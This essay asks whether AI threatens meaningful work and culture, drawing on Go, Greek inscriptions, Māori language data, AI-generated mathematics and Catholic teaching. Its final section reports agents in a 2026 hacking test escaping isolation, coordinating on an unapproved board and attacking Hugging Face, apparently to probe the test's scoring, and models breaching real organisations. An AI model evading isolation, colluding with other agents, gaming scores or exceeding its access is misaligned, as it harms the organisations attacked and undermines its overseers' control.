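The usual objection to this worry is that most work has never been an achievement. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about quitting his job, cycling to Tibet and reading philosophy. Many overworked young Chinese took up the phrase. Lederman uses the story to argue that philosophers who mourn the end of work are often mourning jobs like their own. He also calls it narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because one can no longer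 be the hero who relieves it.

Surveys only partly support the objection. When YouGov asked British workers in 2015 whether their job made a meaningful contribution to the world, 37% said it did not. But in a large European survey the same year, only about 5% of employees said they rarely or never did useful work. Many people apparently think their job is useful without thinking it matters much to the world, and automation would take that usefulness from them.

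The jobs at risk have also changed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares estimates of which occupations machines could take over with workers' ratings of their jobs. In estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs were those that workers found less satisfying and meaningful. In estimates from 2023, that pattern had disappeared and the exposed occupations included teachers, therapists and senior executives, which makes it harder to argue that machines will take only the work nobody wants. However, these estimates measure what AI could do, not what has happened, and a therapist who no longer has to write up her notes may like her job more.

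Another objection is that the leisured classes managed without jobs for centuries. Charles Darwin never needed a salary and had plenty of purpose. But Darwin could not look up the answer to his question, and many rich landowners had estates to run and seats in Parliament. Florence Nightingale described leisure without such work in *Cassandra*, an essay she wrote in the 1850s about women of her own class. They had education and servants, but their families felt free to interrupt them because nothing they did was supposed to matter. She found this unbearable and went into nursing. Her case shows that some people need to be needed, but not that everyone does, since plenty of other rich people were happy with hunting and cards.

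Unemployment is also a poor guide to how people would live if machines did their work. After the factory closed in Marienthal, an Austrian village that sociologists studied in the early 1930s, people had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and walked more slowly down the street. But they were also poor, and ashamed of being out of work in a country that expected men to have jobs. Nobody has studied a whole society that lost its work but kept its income.

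The people most likely to suffer are those who have already built their lives around a job. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, criticises the common reply that the unemployed can find meaning in family, sport or volunteering. He argues that what can matter to someone depends on her history and the society around her, so an excellent source of meaning may still be of little use to her. A 55-year-old translator cannot start caring about sailing just because it is worthwhile, especially while her friends still go to work.

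Lederman expects to be one of these people. He compares his feelings to those of his wife's family in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps whose dialects have separate words for chestnuts that have been boiled, dried or made into porridge. The old grieve because the young no longer speak the dialects, but they do not want to go back to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. He thinks that a world without necessary work could likewise be better overall, even if what it replaced was worth grieving for, and that his grandchildren will know how to live in it.

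He may be right about the grandchildren, since people who have never had jobs will not miss them. But they will still need something to do, and they will have to learn from other people the purposes most likely to last once machines do the work better, such as helping to make up the quorum of ten for Jewish prayers or playing in goal on Saturdays.

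## The case that AI could enrich culture

Optimists about AI and culture claim that AI produces works and ideas that people can take up, teaches people, recovers lost texts and languages, opens up culture to those who lacked the money, training or eyesight for it, and does chores, which leaves people more time for everything else. For example, an amateur goalkeeper could use AI to study how strikers take penalties, and a choir singer could ask it to explain a difficult score. Any of these five claims could be true while the others were false. All of them depend on people taking part, because culture is what people learn from one another, and a machine-made song adds nothing to it until somebody sings it.

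### Go and chess since the machines won

The best evidence that machines can give people new ideas comes from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any human player to estimate how much each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made, and they identified moves that did not appear in the earlier record. They found that professionals played better and made more novel moves after AlphaGo, and that novel moves became associated with better decisions.

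A program scored the moves, so players could raise their scores by memorising the moves it rated highest, without necessarily understanding them. A later study of about 750,000 moves, by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, found that play improved most early in the game and that young professionals improved most. Good advice is valuable in the opening because it is the most uncertain part of a game of Go, but the opening is also the easiest part to memorise. Still, people cannot memorise a whole game, and players who had merely copied the machine would not have kept finding moves that had never been recorded before.

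Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, took no comfort in any of this. He retired three years later, aged 36, and told a Korean news agency that even if he became the best player in the world there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. He has since said that he learned Go as an art that two people make together, and that studying with a program is more like checking an answer key. Better moves did not make up for what he had lost, and that loss could not be measured by studying moves.

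People still play chess in large numbers, although machines have been stronger than the best players since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in 2025 that it had 200 million members. Many of those accounts must be idle, and the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy brought in many beginners. Go has done less well in South Korea, where Myongji University decided to close the Go department it had run since 1997, citing its finances and the falling number of players. Whether people play seems to depend more on fashion, money and rival entertainments than on how strong the machines are.

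Chess players have also changed their game in response to computers. Computers turned the opening into a test of memory, so some leading players, including Magnus Carlsen, now promote a version in which the pieces on the back row are shuffled before each game. This is a fairly clear case of renewal, and it was possible because players run their own tournaments and can ban machines from them. A publisher who can get a passable novel for free doesn't have the same reason to exclude AI.

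### Reading damaged texts

The ancient Greeks carved laws, treaties and epitaphs in stone, and most of the stones have pieces missing. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published Ithaca, a program trained on about 78,000 inscriptions to suggest the missing letters. To test it, the researchers hid letters in texts they already knew. Historians working alone restored 25% of the passages correctly, Ithaca alone restored 62%, and historians who could see Ithaca's suggestions restored 72%.

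In the diagnosis trial, by contrast, doctors with GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 on its own. The historians may have improved on Ithaca because it gave them a ranked list of possibilities to choose from and showed which surviving letters it had relied on. Very few historians took part in the Ithaca study. In 2025 the team tested Aeneas, a successor for Latin, with 23 historians, who judged the similar inscriptions it found to be a useful starting point in 90% of cases.

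A restoration of this sort is the most likely wording given everything else that survives, but whoever paid for the stone may have wanted to say something unusual. Editors have long put restored letters in brackets so that readers can distinguish them from the letters that survive on the stone. If the brackets are lost when somebody copies the text into a database, people will use the restored letters as evidence for later restorations.

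This danger is smaller when AI is used to read the scrolls of Herculaneum. Vesuvius buried a library of them in AD 79 and turned them to charcoal, and they crumble if anyone tries to unroll them. In February 2024 three students won a $700,000 prize for recovering more than 2,000 letters from X-ray scans of a scroll that was still rolled up. Their software detected traces of ink and had no model of Greek, so it could not invent a plausible sentence. Specialists in papyri then read the text. The passage is probably by the philosopher Philodemus and discusses whether scarce things give more pleasure than plentiful ones.

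Nobody had read those lines for more than nineteen centuries. Recovering them clearly enriched culture, but it depended on a few scholars who could still read damaged Greek. If students stopped learning that skill because programs did it faster, the programs would still recover text from scrolls, but fewer people could tell whether a reading was right.

### Languages and who owns the recordings

For a living language, the hard question is often who controls the recordings. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its archive of native speakers. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 signed up and recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. The broadcaster built its own speech recogniser, turned down a foreign company that offered to buy recordings, and lets others use the data only for projects that benefit Māori.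 OpenAI later released a recogniser trained partly on Māori recordings from the web, and people at Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked for permission.

An older dispute that did not involve AI explains why they cared. The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit, spent years recording Lakota elders in the United States and then copyrighted the textbooks and dictionaries it made from the recordings. The consortium had done useful work, but Lakota people found that they needed an outsider's permission to copy their grandparents' words. In 2022 the tribal council at Standing Rock voted to banish the consortium.

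Control also affects quality, because a community that runs its own model can correct its grammatical mistakes. The Greenlandic Wikipedia, by contrast, filled up with machine text that too few speakers could check. Even a very good model would not be enough by itself, since a child who practises Māori with a program will keep speaking it only if she has people to speak it to.

### Teaching, access and free time

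AI tutors can reach pupils who have no good teacher, although in the Turkish trial, pupils who used even the carefully designed tutor did no better in the exam than those who used books and notes. The claim that AI widens access to culture is stronger. A blind visitor to a gallery can photograph a painting, ask what is in it, and then ask what the woman on the left is holding. Before, she needed a patient friend or an audio guide that covered that picture. But if the program mistakes a letter for a fan, she is the person least able to notice. AI can also help people create, but in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI ideas that helped weaker writers also made the stories more alike.

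The evidence about free time is less encouraging. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024, and those who used chatbots reported saving roughly 3% of their working time, or about an hour a week. Most of them spent it on other tasks at work. Newer systems can do much more, so they may now save workers a whole morning each week. But employers usually decide how that time is used, and few will give it to workers for cultural activities.

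### Mathematics that few people can read

The restored scroll and the new Go moves reached people who knew how to use them. Mathematics is a test case for what happens when machines produce results faster than anyone can absorb them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents showed that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics.

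A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had set the model about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts as close to 1 as you like, but the manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

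Other reactions were less admiring. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* says that only about 300 of the results were in a form that a computer can check line by line, and that mathematicians found nonsensical explanations and work others had already done. OpenAI has withdrawn or corrected several papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not make sense of the paper. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

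### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

Better models could correct errors and bad writing, but correct proofs might still not be enough. William Thurston, an American mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, an essay he finished in 1993, that mathematicians succeed when people come to understand and think about mathematics more clearly, rather than by meeting a quota of theorems. He gave the example of a beginner with a computer who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises that she didn't want the list.

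Thurston's example from research was the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. The proof was controversial, and Thurston thought this was mainly because people wanted to know why four colours were enough, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

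He also described a time when he had proved things too fast himself. As a young man he proved a string of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and warning students off it. Thurston thought it still had good questions, but his papers were hard to learn from because they assumed a lot that was only in his head. He had also left others little to get credit for, and he had not realised how much they wanted to understand things for themselves.

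When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he behaved differently. He sent notes on his way of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He was slow to publish proofs, which left others room to find their own, and the field flourished. He felt he had avoided leaving behind an "unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners".

OpenAI's release looks much more like Thurston's work on foliations than his notes. The papers are hard to read, and whoever explains one will not get credit for the theorem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says the release has wiped out some young mathematicians' research programmes, according to Tom's Hardware. He is not a neutral witness, because he is in a dispute with OpenAI over whether it used his ideas on Navier–Stokes, which the company denies. But he is describing what Thurston saw happen to the study of foliations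 when one person proved theorems unusually fast.

### Whether a proof that nobody understands enriches a culture

If a computer has checked every line of a proof that no person can follow, people may still understand what it proves, and that can be very valuable. For example, many mathematics papers begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis would turn all their conclusions into theorems, even if nobody could say why the proof worked. The statement would enter the culture at once because people could use and teach it. The proof itself would be no more a part of the culture than rongorongo, the undeciphered script of Easter Island, is now.

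An AI's result might enter human culture later, as people come to understand it. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, left notebooks with thousands of formulas and hardly any proofs. In his last letter to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, he described what he called mock theta functions, and nobody worked out properly what they were until 2002. Few people would deny that the notebooks enriched mathematics in the meantime, because people spent those eighty years learning from them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an earlier result, a disproof the company's model found in May 2026, has similarly inspired further work already. The disproof concerned how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart.

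Ramanujan's readers, however, had a strong incentive to work on his results, because he had left out the proofs and whoever found one could publish it. A model that supplies the proof but not the insight takes away the proving, which is the part of the job that gets mathematicians hired.

### How mathematicians have responded

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a letter saying that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians were "severely misaligned". They wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compared the companies' approach to dropping someone on the summit of Everest by air, according to Hindustan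 Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. The comparison works if the point of mathematics is the work of reaching a result, but someone who only wants the result would choose to get it from AI.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the British medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example of what people learn while working towards an answer. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and wrote down the gaps between them, 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those gaps were 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He tried other powers and found that the process always ends in a constant, which is 6 (3 × 2 × 1) for cubes and 24 for fourth powers. He made no progress on the theorem itself. A child who asked a chatbot today would learn that Andrew Wiles has already proved it, and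 might not go on to discover the pattern.

Some replies to the letter defend AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he says that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not digested. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages across hundreds of papers. He also says that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that we have satellites.

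Every part of the classification had somebody who understood it, even if Nguyen is right that no individual understands everything they use. As those people grew old, a few of them began writing a shorter version because they feared that nobody would be able to follow the original after they died. They evidently did not think it was enough for the theorem to be true. Longitude is also a poor comparison, because sailors only wanted to know their position, which satellites can provide. Thurston's mathematicians want to understand something themselves, so a machine that understands it for them does not meet that need.

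M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich who replied to the letter on the same site, thinks the medallists should put more of the blame on their own profession. Universities have spent decades hiring people for the number of papers they produce, so it would be odd to blame machines for getting very good at producing them. He also sees no reason to assume that AI will master only proofs. If he is right, a later model could explain its proofs clearly. The complaint about unreadable manuscripts would then disappear, but mathematicians would need a reason to learn the explanations.

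At a meeting in OpenAI's offices in August, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described a worst case in which human expertise in mathematics could be "totally lost", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Peter Scholze, a German Fields medallist, is trying to avoid this in his own work by thinking about mathematics without AI. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he compares ideas to children, who have to grow up over years among people.

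### What photography did to painting

Optimists often answer such fears by pointing to painting. Photography arrived in 1839 and ruined the trade of painting miniature portraits within about a generation, though some of the painters became photographers or tinted other people's prints. Other painters turned to what cameras captured badly, such as colour, movement and how a scene feels to a viewer. The Impressionists held their first exhibition, in 1874, in the photographer Nadar's old studio. On this account, the camera took over the dull part of painting and pushed painters into their most inventive period for centuries, while photography gave people a second art to practise.

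Photography must have had some influence on nineteenth-century painting, but painters also had ready-made paint in tubes, railways to take them into the country and Japanese prints to learn from, so nobody can say how much the camera contributed. Early cameras also left a great deal that only painters could do, because they could not record colour or show anything that had never stood in front of a lens. An image model can do both, and it can imitate a new style soon after somebody invents one.

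Another precedent ended worse. When sound films came in at the end of the 1920s, cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent ones. Audiences got excellent recorded scores, but the trade of playing for films in local cinemas almost died out, and no new art form gave the pianists work. Farrell and colleagues say that some cultural technologies have had limited effects while others have transformed societies "for good and ill". To know which kind AI resembles, we would have to look at what it leaves people to do, which changes with each new model.

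### Spirit and intelligence

The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski is hopeful about AI in his book *Die vierte Kränkung* ("the fourth humiliation"), which a columnist summarises in Mint (2026). The title refers to three humiliations that Sigmund Freud listed in 1917. Copernicus had removed humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin had shown that people were related to apes, and Freud, by his own account, had shown that people were not masters of their own minds. Safranski's fourth is that machines now outdo people at thinking.

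Safranski argues that the earlier blows did people good, and that this one can too. After Darwin, people consoled themselves with the idea that intelligence made them special. He thinks AI shows that this was a mistake, because what sets people apart is *Geist*, or spirit, the inner life of a being that hopes, fears and suffers. AI can reproduce the patterns that this inner life leaves in language, and he calls it "dead spirit". He warns that people may fall for the imitation, like the young man in E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* who loves a mechanical woman and goes mad when he finds out.

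The columnist objects that AI might one day become conscious, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. Another difficulty, even if it never does, is that an inner life alone does not give people a culture. The citizens of the machine-run country hope and suffer as much as anybody, but they have no songs or laws of their own through which to express this. The kind of spirit Safranski admires has to be expressed through something, and people have to learn how to do that. The novelist Arundhati Roy, whom the column also quotes, wonders whether later generations will ever feel the pain and pleasure of solving an equation or making flawed music themselves.

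He may still be right that AI will change what people admire, and for the better. Schools and employers have prized cleverness, and a society that valued kindness or courage more would gain something. The wish to understand also doesn't depend on his uncertain premise. Thurston's mathematicians wanted to see for themselves why a theorem was true, and they would want this even if a conscious machine had seen it first.

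### Whether culture was already failing

The American economist Robin Hanson thinks culture was already in serious trouble before AI, whereas people who fear for culture usually assume it was fairly healthy. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that the world's cultures now change faster from within, face much weaker selection and differ much less from one another than they did a few centuries ago.

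Hanson means norms and marks of status, not songs or technology, which still vary and compete. One person can't easily change norms or marks of status alone because the people around her share them. A family cannot make early marriage respectable by itself, for example. Hanson thinks such norms improve mainly when whole cultures with good ones outlast those with bad ones. Famine, war and disease used to bring this about. Now that people are rich and relatively safe, and imitate one another across the globe, bad norms can spread everywhere unchecked. He blames this drift for falling birth rates. Fewer people will mean less innovation, and he estimates that the world has a little over half a century's worth of progress left at the old pace.

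His remedy is to let AI go through the selection that people now escape. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he observes that most people hate the idea of markets running all of human life but don't much mind markets running AI. Competition between AI systems could then produce cultures that work. This might not happen if people loved AIs enough to protect them from the market, or feared them enough to tie them to human values. In a third post on Overcoming Bias, he proposes a remedy that does not need AI, in which people learn to steer culture deliberately, build governments able to do it, and come to value whatever helps a culture last. He thinks changing people's values would be the hardest part.

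Birth rates have fallen. South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. It is much less clear that drifting norms are to blame, since contraception, expensive housing and better jobs for women would also lower birth rates. Hanson himself calls the net drift plausible but not obvious. Selection between cultures also continues. The Amish population in the United States doubles roughly every twenty years, and if that continued long enough, Amish norms would become very common.

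Even if Hanson is right about the problem, his solution may not enrich human culture. One of his readers asks why people should want AI cultures to be "more adaptive" when the obvious adaptation would be to exclude people. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same process and regard it as the danger. A culture that survived by making money for the owners of AI systems could be inventive and long-lived, but AIs would be the ones advancing it, and people might understand none of it.

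The diagnosis also corrects the common mistake of comparing AI with a culture that would otherwise stay the same. If populations shrink, many crafts and small languages will lose learners whatever happens with AI, and Henrich's model predicts that skill will decline too. Machine-searchable recordings, or an AI tutor that can teach timber jointing, might then preserve some that would otherwise have died out.

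### What enrichment depends on

All of these benefits depend on people who still practise. Historians could improve on Ithaca's results because they had spent years reading Greek inscriptions without it, and nobody will get that good by approving its suggestions. A university that looks only at results might ask why it should train more historians when Ithaca alone is more accurate than they are. Historians using Ithaca raise its accuracy from 62% to 72%, but the next version could eliminate that gain. The university would then need a reason other than accuracy to train people to read Greek.

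People also have to understand what they receive, and someone has to pay for the time this takes. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops on its major results. Mathematics departments could do more by hiring people who explain machine proofs well, though this would mean turning down some candidates who have proved more theorems. Thurston wanted departments to value a far wider range of work than proving theorems. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, helped write a declaration in Leiden on how mathematics should adapt to AI. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) says that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

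People also need to be able to choose what they take from machines. Te Hiku could turn down a buyer because it held the recordings, and chess players could shuffle the pieces on the back row because they ran the tournaments. A young mathematician has less freedom. If she spends three years understanding one of the 722 manuscripts while her rivals use AI to publish thirty papers, she needs a department that will still hire her.

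## What meaning-based objections add to safety concerns

An AI system that no terrorist could use might still leave a mathematician with nothing to prove, and hiring her in a university department would not stop AI from helping a terrorist. The risk of terrorism looks far more urgent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade at about 10%. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed. If they are even roughly right, it is fair to ask why anyone should worry about who writes essays on *Macbeth*.

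### If AI were perfectly safe

It is easier to judge whether an objection would still stand if AI worked safely when "safely" means three things. AI is controllable, so the people in charge can always correct it or switch it off. It is reliable, so it does what they ask without mistakes. And nobody misuses it by deliberately using it to hurt or cheat others. Many objections would only partly remain under these conditions, because they combine a safety concern with something else.

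| Objection | With perfectly safe AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters use bots to take musicians' royalties | Vanishes | Nobody misuses AI |
| Bad machine translations fill the Greenlandic Wikipedia | Vanishes | The translations are good |
| Harmful ideas spread among AI systems | Shrinks | People can stop them, if they notice and want to |
| Doctors get worse at finding growths without AI | Shrinks | Patients are safe, but fewer people understand the work |
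| Stories and emails grow alike | Stands | Most people still accept the default style |
| Nobody cares whether a student wrote the essay | Stands | The essay was never faulty |
| Machines prove theorems that nobody understands | Stands | The proofs are correct |
| Nobody needs people's work | Stands and grows | Safe AI can take over more of it |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that safety research will solve every problem. A hospital keeps some of its doctors because AI makes mistakes, so an AI that made none would remove a reason to train doctors.

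The answers depend on how one defines the conditions. If a teenager who lets a chatbot do his homework is "misusing" it, his case drops off the list, but only because of how "misuse" is defined. The conditions also don't specify who controls the AI, so they could be met by a company with perfect control of a system that a million people rely on but have no say in. An objection can also stay on the list without being a good one. The objection that AI will make typefaces uglier has nothing to do with safety, but it may not matter much.

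### Whether existential risk already covers the loss

Some people who accept all this would still say that the critics add nothing, because anyone trying to prevent existential catastrophes has already counted the loss of culture. The best version of their argument goes like this:

1. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential.
2. Extinction would do so, and would also end every culture at once.
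3. If people survived but could never again understand or renew their culture, that would destroy much of their potential too.
4. Smaller or temporary cultural losses matter much less.
5. So people who work to prevent existential catastrophes already have every important reason that the critics could give them.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, helps make the third step believable by describing a catastrophe that needs no rogue AI. He assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI system pursues its goal without limit. He claims that AI will cause several harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and unemployment, and that these will make one another worse, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately. For example, people who have lost their jobs might be more willing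 to believe propaganda, and a government that feared them might watch them more closely. He also claims that the result could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales says only that this is plausible enough to be worth studying, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail without proving that it will.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, a definition that would include cultural harms more directly. By this definition, a trial of whether pupils who use chatbots still learn algebra is safety research. They complain that people in the field often talk as if only catastrophes counted, which matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whose views are heard.

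Using "safety" to cover every kind of harm might be a good way to run a research field, but it would not show that safety concerns and meaning-based objections are the same. Similarly, calling burns and broken bones "injuries" does not mean that a plaster cast will treat both. The broad definition would also make the imagined case of perfectly safe AI useless for telling the two worries apart, since an AI system that was safe in this sense would do no harm of any kind.

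The machine-run country is a problem for the argument about potential. In one sense, its citizens still have all their potential, because they could start learning law tomorrow. Even if they didn't for a thousand years, this would not count as an existential catastrophe. If potential instead means how good the future is likely to be, the country may have lost a great deal. But that requires a reason why life under laws that nobody understands is worse, even when the verdicts are fair and the streets are safe. The definition of existential risk does not provide one, though a meaning-based objection might.

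People in the AI industry may already disagree about whether replacing humanity with happy AIs would be a loss. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. A utilitarian judges outcomes by the total amount of well-being in them. One who counted AIs as part of humanity could accept the standard definition of existential risk and still believe that a universe without people fulfilled humanity's potential. Someone who objected would have to explain why losing human beings and their culture would be bad even if total well-being increased.

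The fourth step is also too hasty. Humanity would keep most of its potential if one of its 7,000 languages died or a profession forgot how to do its job. These losses are much smaller than extinction but also much more likely, and someone who counts only existential catastrophes would leave them out. The argument is still right in one respect: extinction would end Welsh poetry too, so people who care about it have a strong reason to support work on safety.

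### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The best-known statement that safe AI could still do great damage comes from Pope Leo XIV (2026). His first encyclical, a letter that sets out Catholic teaching, is about AI. He signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital in the industrial revolution. *Magnifica Humanitas* opens with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. In the biblical story, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them and confuses their language.

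The encyclical is long, and OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas*, a report on its publication, lists subjects from cryptocurrency to war. The part that matters here comes down to an argument of four steps:

1. A person is an end and not a means, and people exist for relationships with one another and with God.
2. When efficiency becomes the highest measure of value, people start to see themselves as projects to optimise.
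3. AI is not morally neutral, because its design and data contain a view of what a person is and what society is for.
4. So AI can dehumanise people even when nobody uses it for a bad purpose.

Leo thinks one must consider the idea of the human person behind a system as well as whether people use it for good or ill. He adds that a "more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people decide what its morality will be. He also says that forcing many people into idleness could lead to "human and cultural impoverishment". All of these objections would stand even if AI were perfectly safe.

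Leo takes safety seriously. His last chapter is about war, and he calls for strict ethical limits on AI weapons. The chapter's title contrasts a "culture of power" with a "civilization of love", so he uses "civilisation" mainly to mean how people treat one another, not a lasting body of culture. But he also wants communities to keep the chance to take part and ask questions, which they could hardly do if they understood nothing.

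Readers who don't believe in God will reject part of the first step, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it. Kant argued that people are ends in themselves without appealing to revelation. The second step is more doubtful, because it is a claim about what happens to people, and Leo supports it mostly with warnings. Someone who uses AI to fill in her tax return and spends the evening with her sister has not started treating herself as a project to optimise. Others may well have, but they might equally have picked up the habit from their employers, fitness trackers or schools, long before chatbots.

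His remark about a "more moral AI" is harder to answer. If a company built a system that treated everybody kindly and gave excellent moral advice, and most of the world came to follow it, a safety researcher would have nothing to complain about. But Catholics and non-Catholics alike could regard it as a loss that a few hundred employees had settled questions people used to argue out in families, churches and parliaments, and that people were following good advice they had no part in forming.

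### Whether talk of extinction misleads

Other critics go further than Leo and say that talk of extinction distracts from the real danger. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman" because AI systems have no feelings and no sense of their place in the world. She thinks that people who call them more than human because they solve problems faster forget most of what a human being is, and that this makes it easier for them to hand over their decisions. In an interview, New Humanist's *How AI prevents progress* (2024), she said that we cede power whenever AI replaces our thinking and deciding, though sometimes institutions take that power from us by replacing us. She accepts that it is sometimes fine to cede it. She begins her book by wondering what happens to a species "when they stop telling their own story", a line that Stanford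 Social Innovation Review quotes in its review, *The AI Mirror*.

In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, from 2023, Nir Eisikovits of the University of Massachusetts Boston made a similar case. He gave three examples of what people might lose:

- judgement, because people who leave decisions about loans or hiring to algorithms get less practice at making them;
- happy accidents, because recommendation systems leave less room for stumbling on a place or a person;
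- critical thinking, because teachers use essays to teach it and chatbots write the essays.

He thought people would survive all this but their lives would be poorer. Bailey and Schneider, in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, likewise want less debate about killer robots and more about harm to people's minds and their freedom to think.

John Ganz made a version of the argument in September 2026, in his newsletter Unpopular Front. He doubts that AI will destroy the species but fears "mass dehumanization". He uses Aristotle's distinction between *techne*, the skill of making things by set procedures, and *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is knowing the right thing to do in a particular case. A teenager can be brilliant at geometry, but practical wisdom takes years of experience with particular people and situations. Ganz thinks that AI has only *techne*. He would expect people to value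 judgement more now that machines can do the technical work, but he sees the humanities in decline. He also sees young people who know the names of fewer politicians, artists and athletes, and he thinks that remembering such things "is culture itself".

These writers claim that cultural harm is serious and, separately, that fears of extinction are exaggerated or unhelpful. The events of 2026 bear mainly on the second claim. Eisikovits argued that AI was far from being able to plan the steps needed to do great damage, and that it lacked independent access to enough critical systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved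 board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Eisikovits's claim about planning is therefore out of date, and his claim about access looks much weaker. Hundreds of agents pursued a shared goal and got into a real company's systems, though not a power station's. In 2024 Vallor said that such systems only mirror common patterns, citing models that could not work out how to take one goat across a river in a boat. That view is hard to reconcile with agents that broke into a company's systems, or with models that prove new theorems. But she also agreed with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that putting unreliable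 systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons is dangerous, and the incidents support that warning. They don't show that the agents felt anything, but a break-in does the same damage whether or not the agents are conscious.

Ganz wrote after these incidents, so his argument cannot have relied on AI being unable to do such things. His distinction may even help the people he disagrees with. Aristotle also described a third ability, cleverness, which is being good at reaching whatever goal one has. It is admirable if the goal is good and mere cunning if it is not. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack was clever, but no sensible person in the agents' position would have thought it right. If Ganz is right that AI cannot have practical wisdom, making it cleverer is dangerous, which is roughly what people who fear extinction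 have been saying.

None of this makes extinction likely. The agents were taking part in tests, nobody died, and getting into a company's computers is very far from killing eight billion people. Someone can reasonably think 10% is much too high, but it is harder to keep calling the whole worry science fiction.

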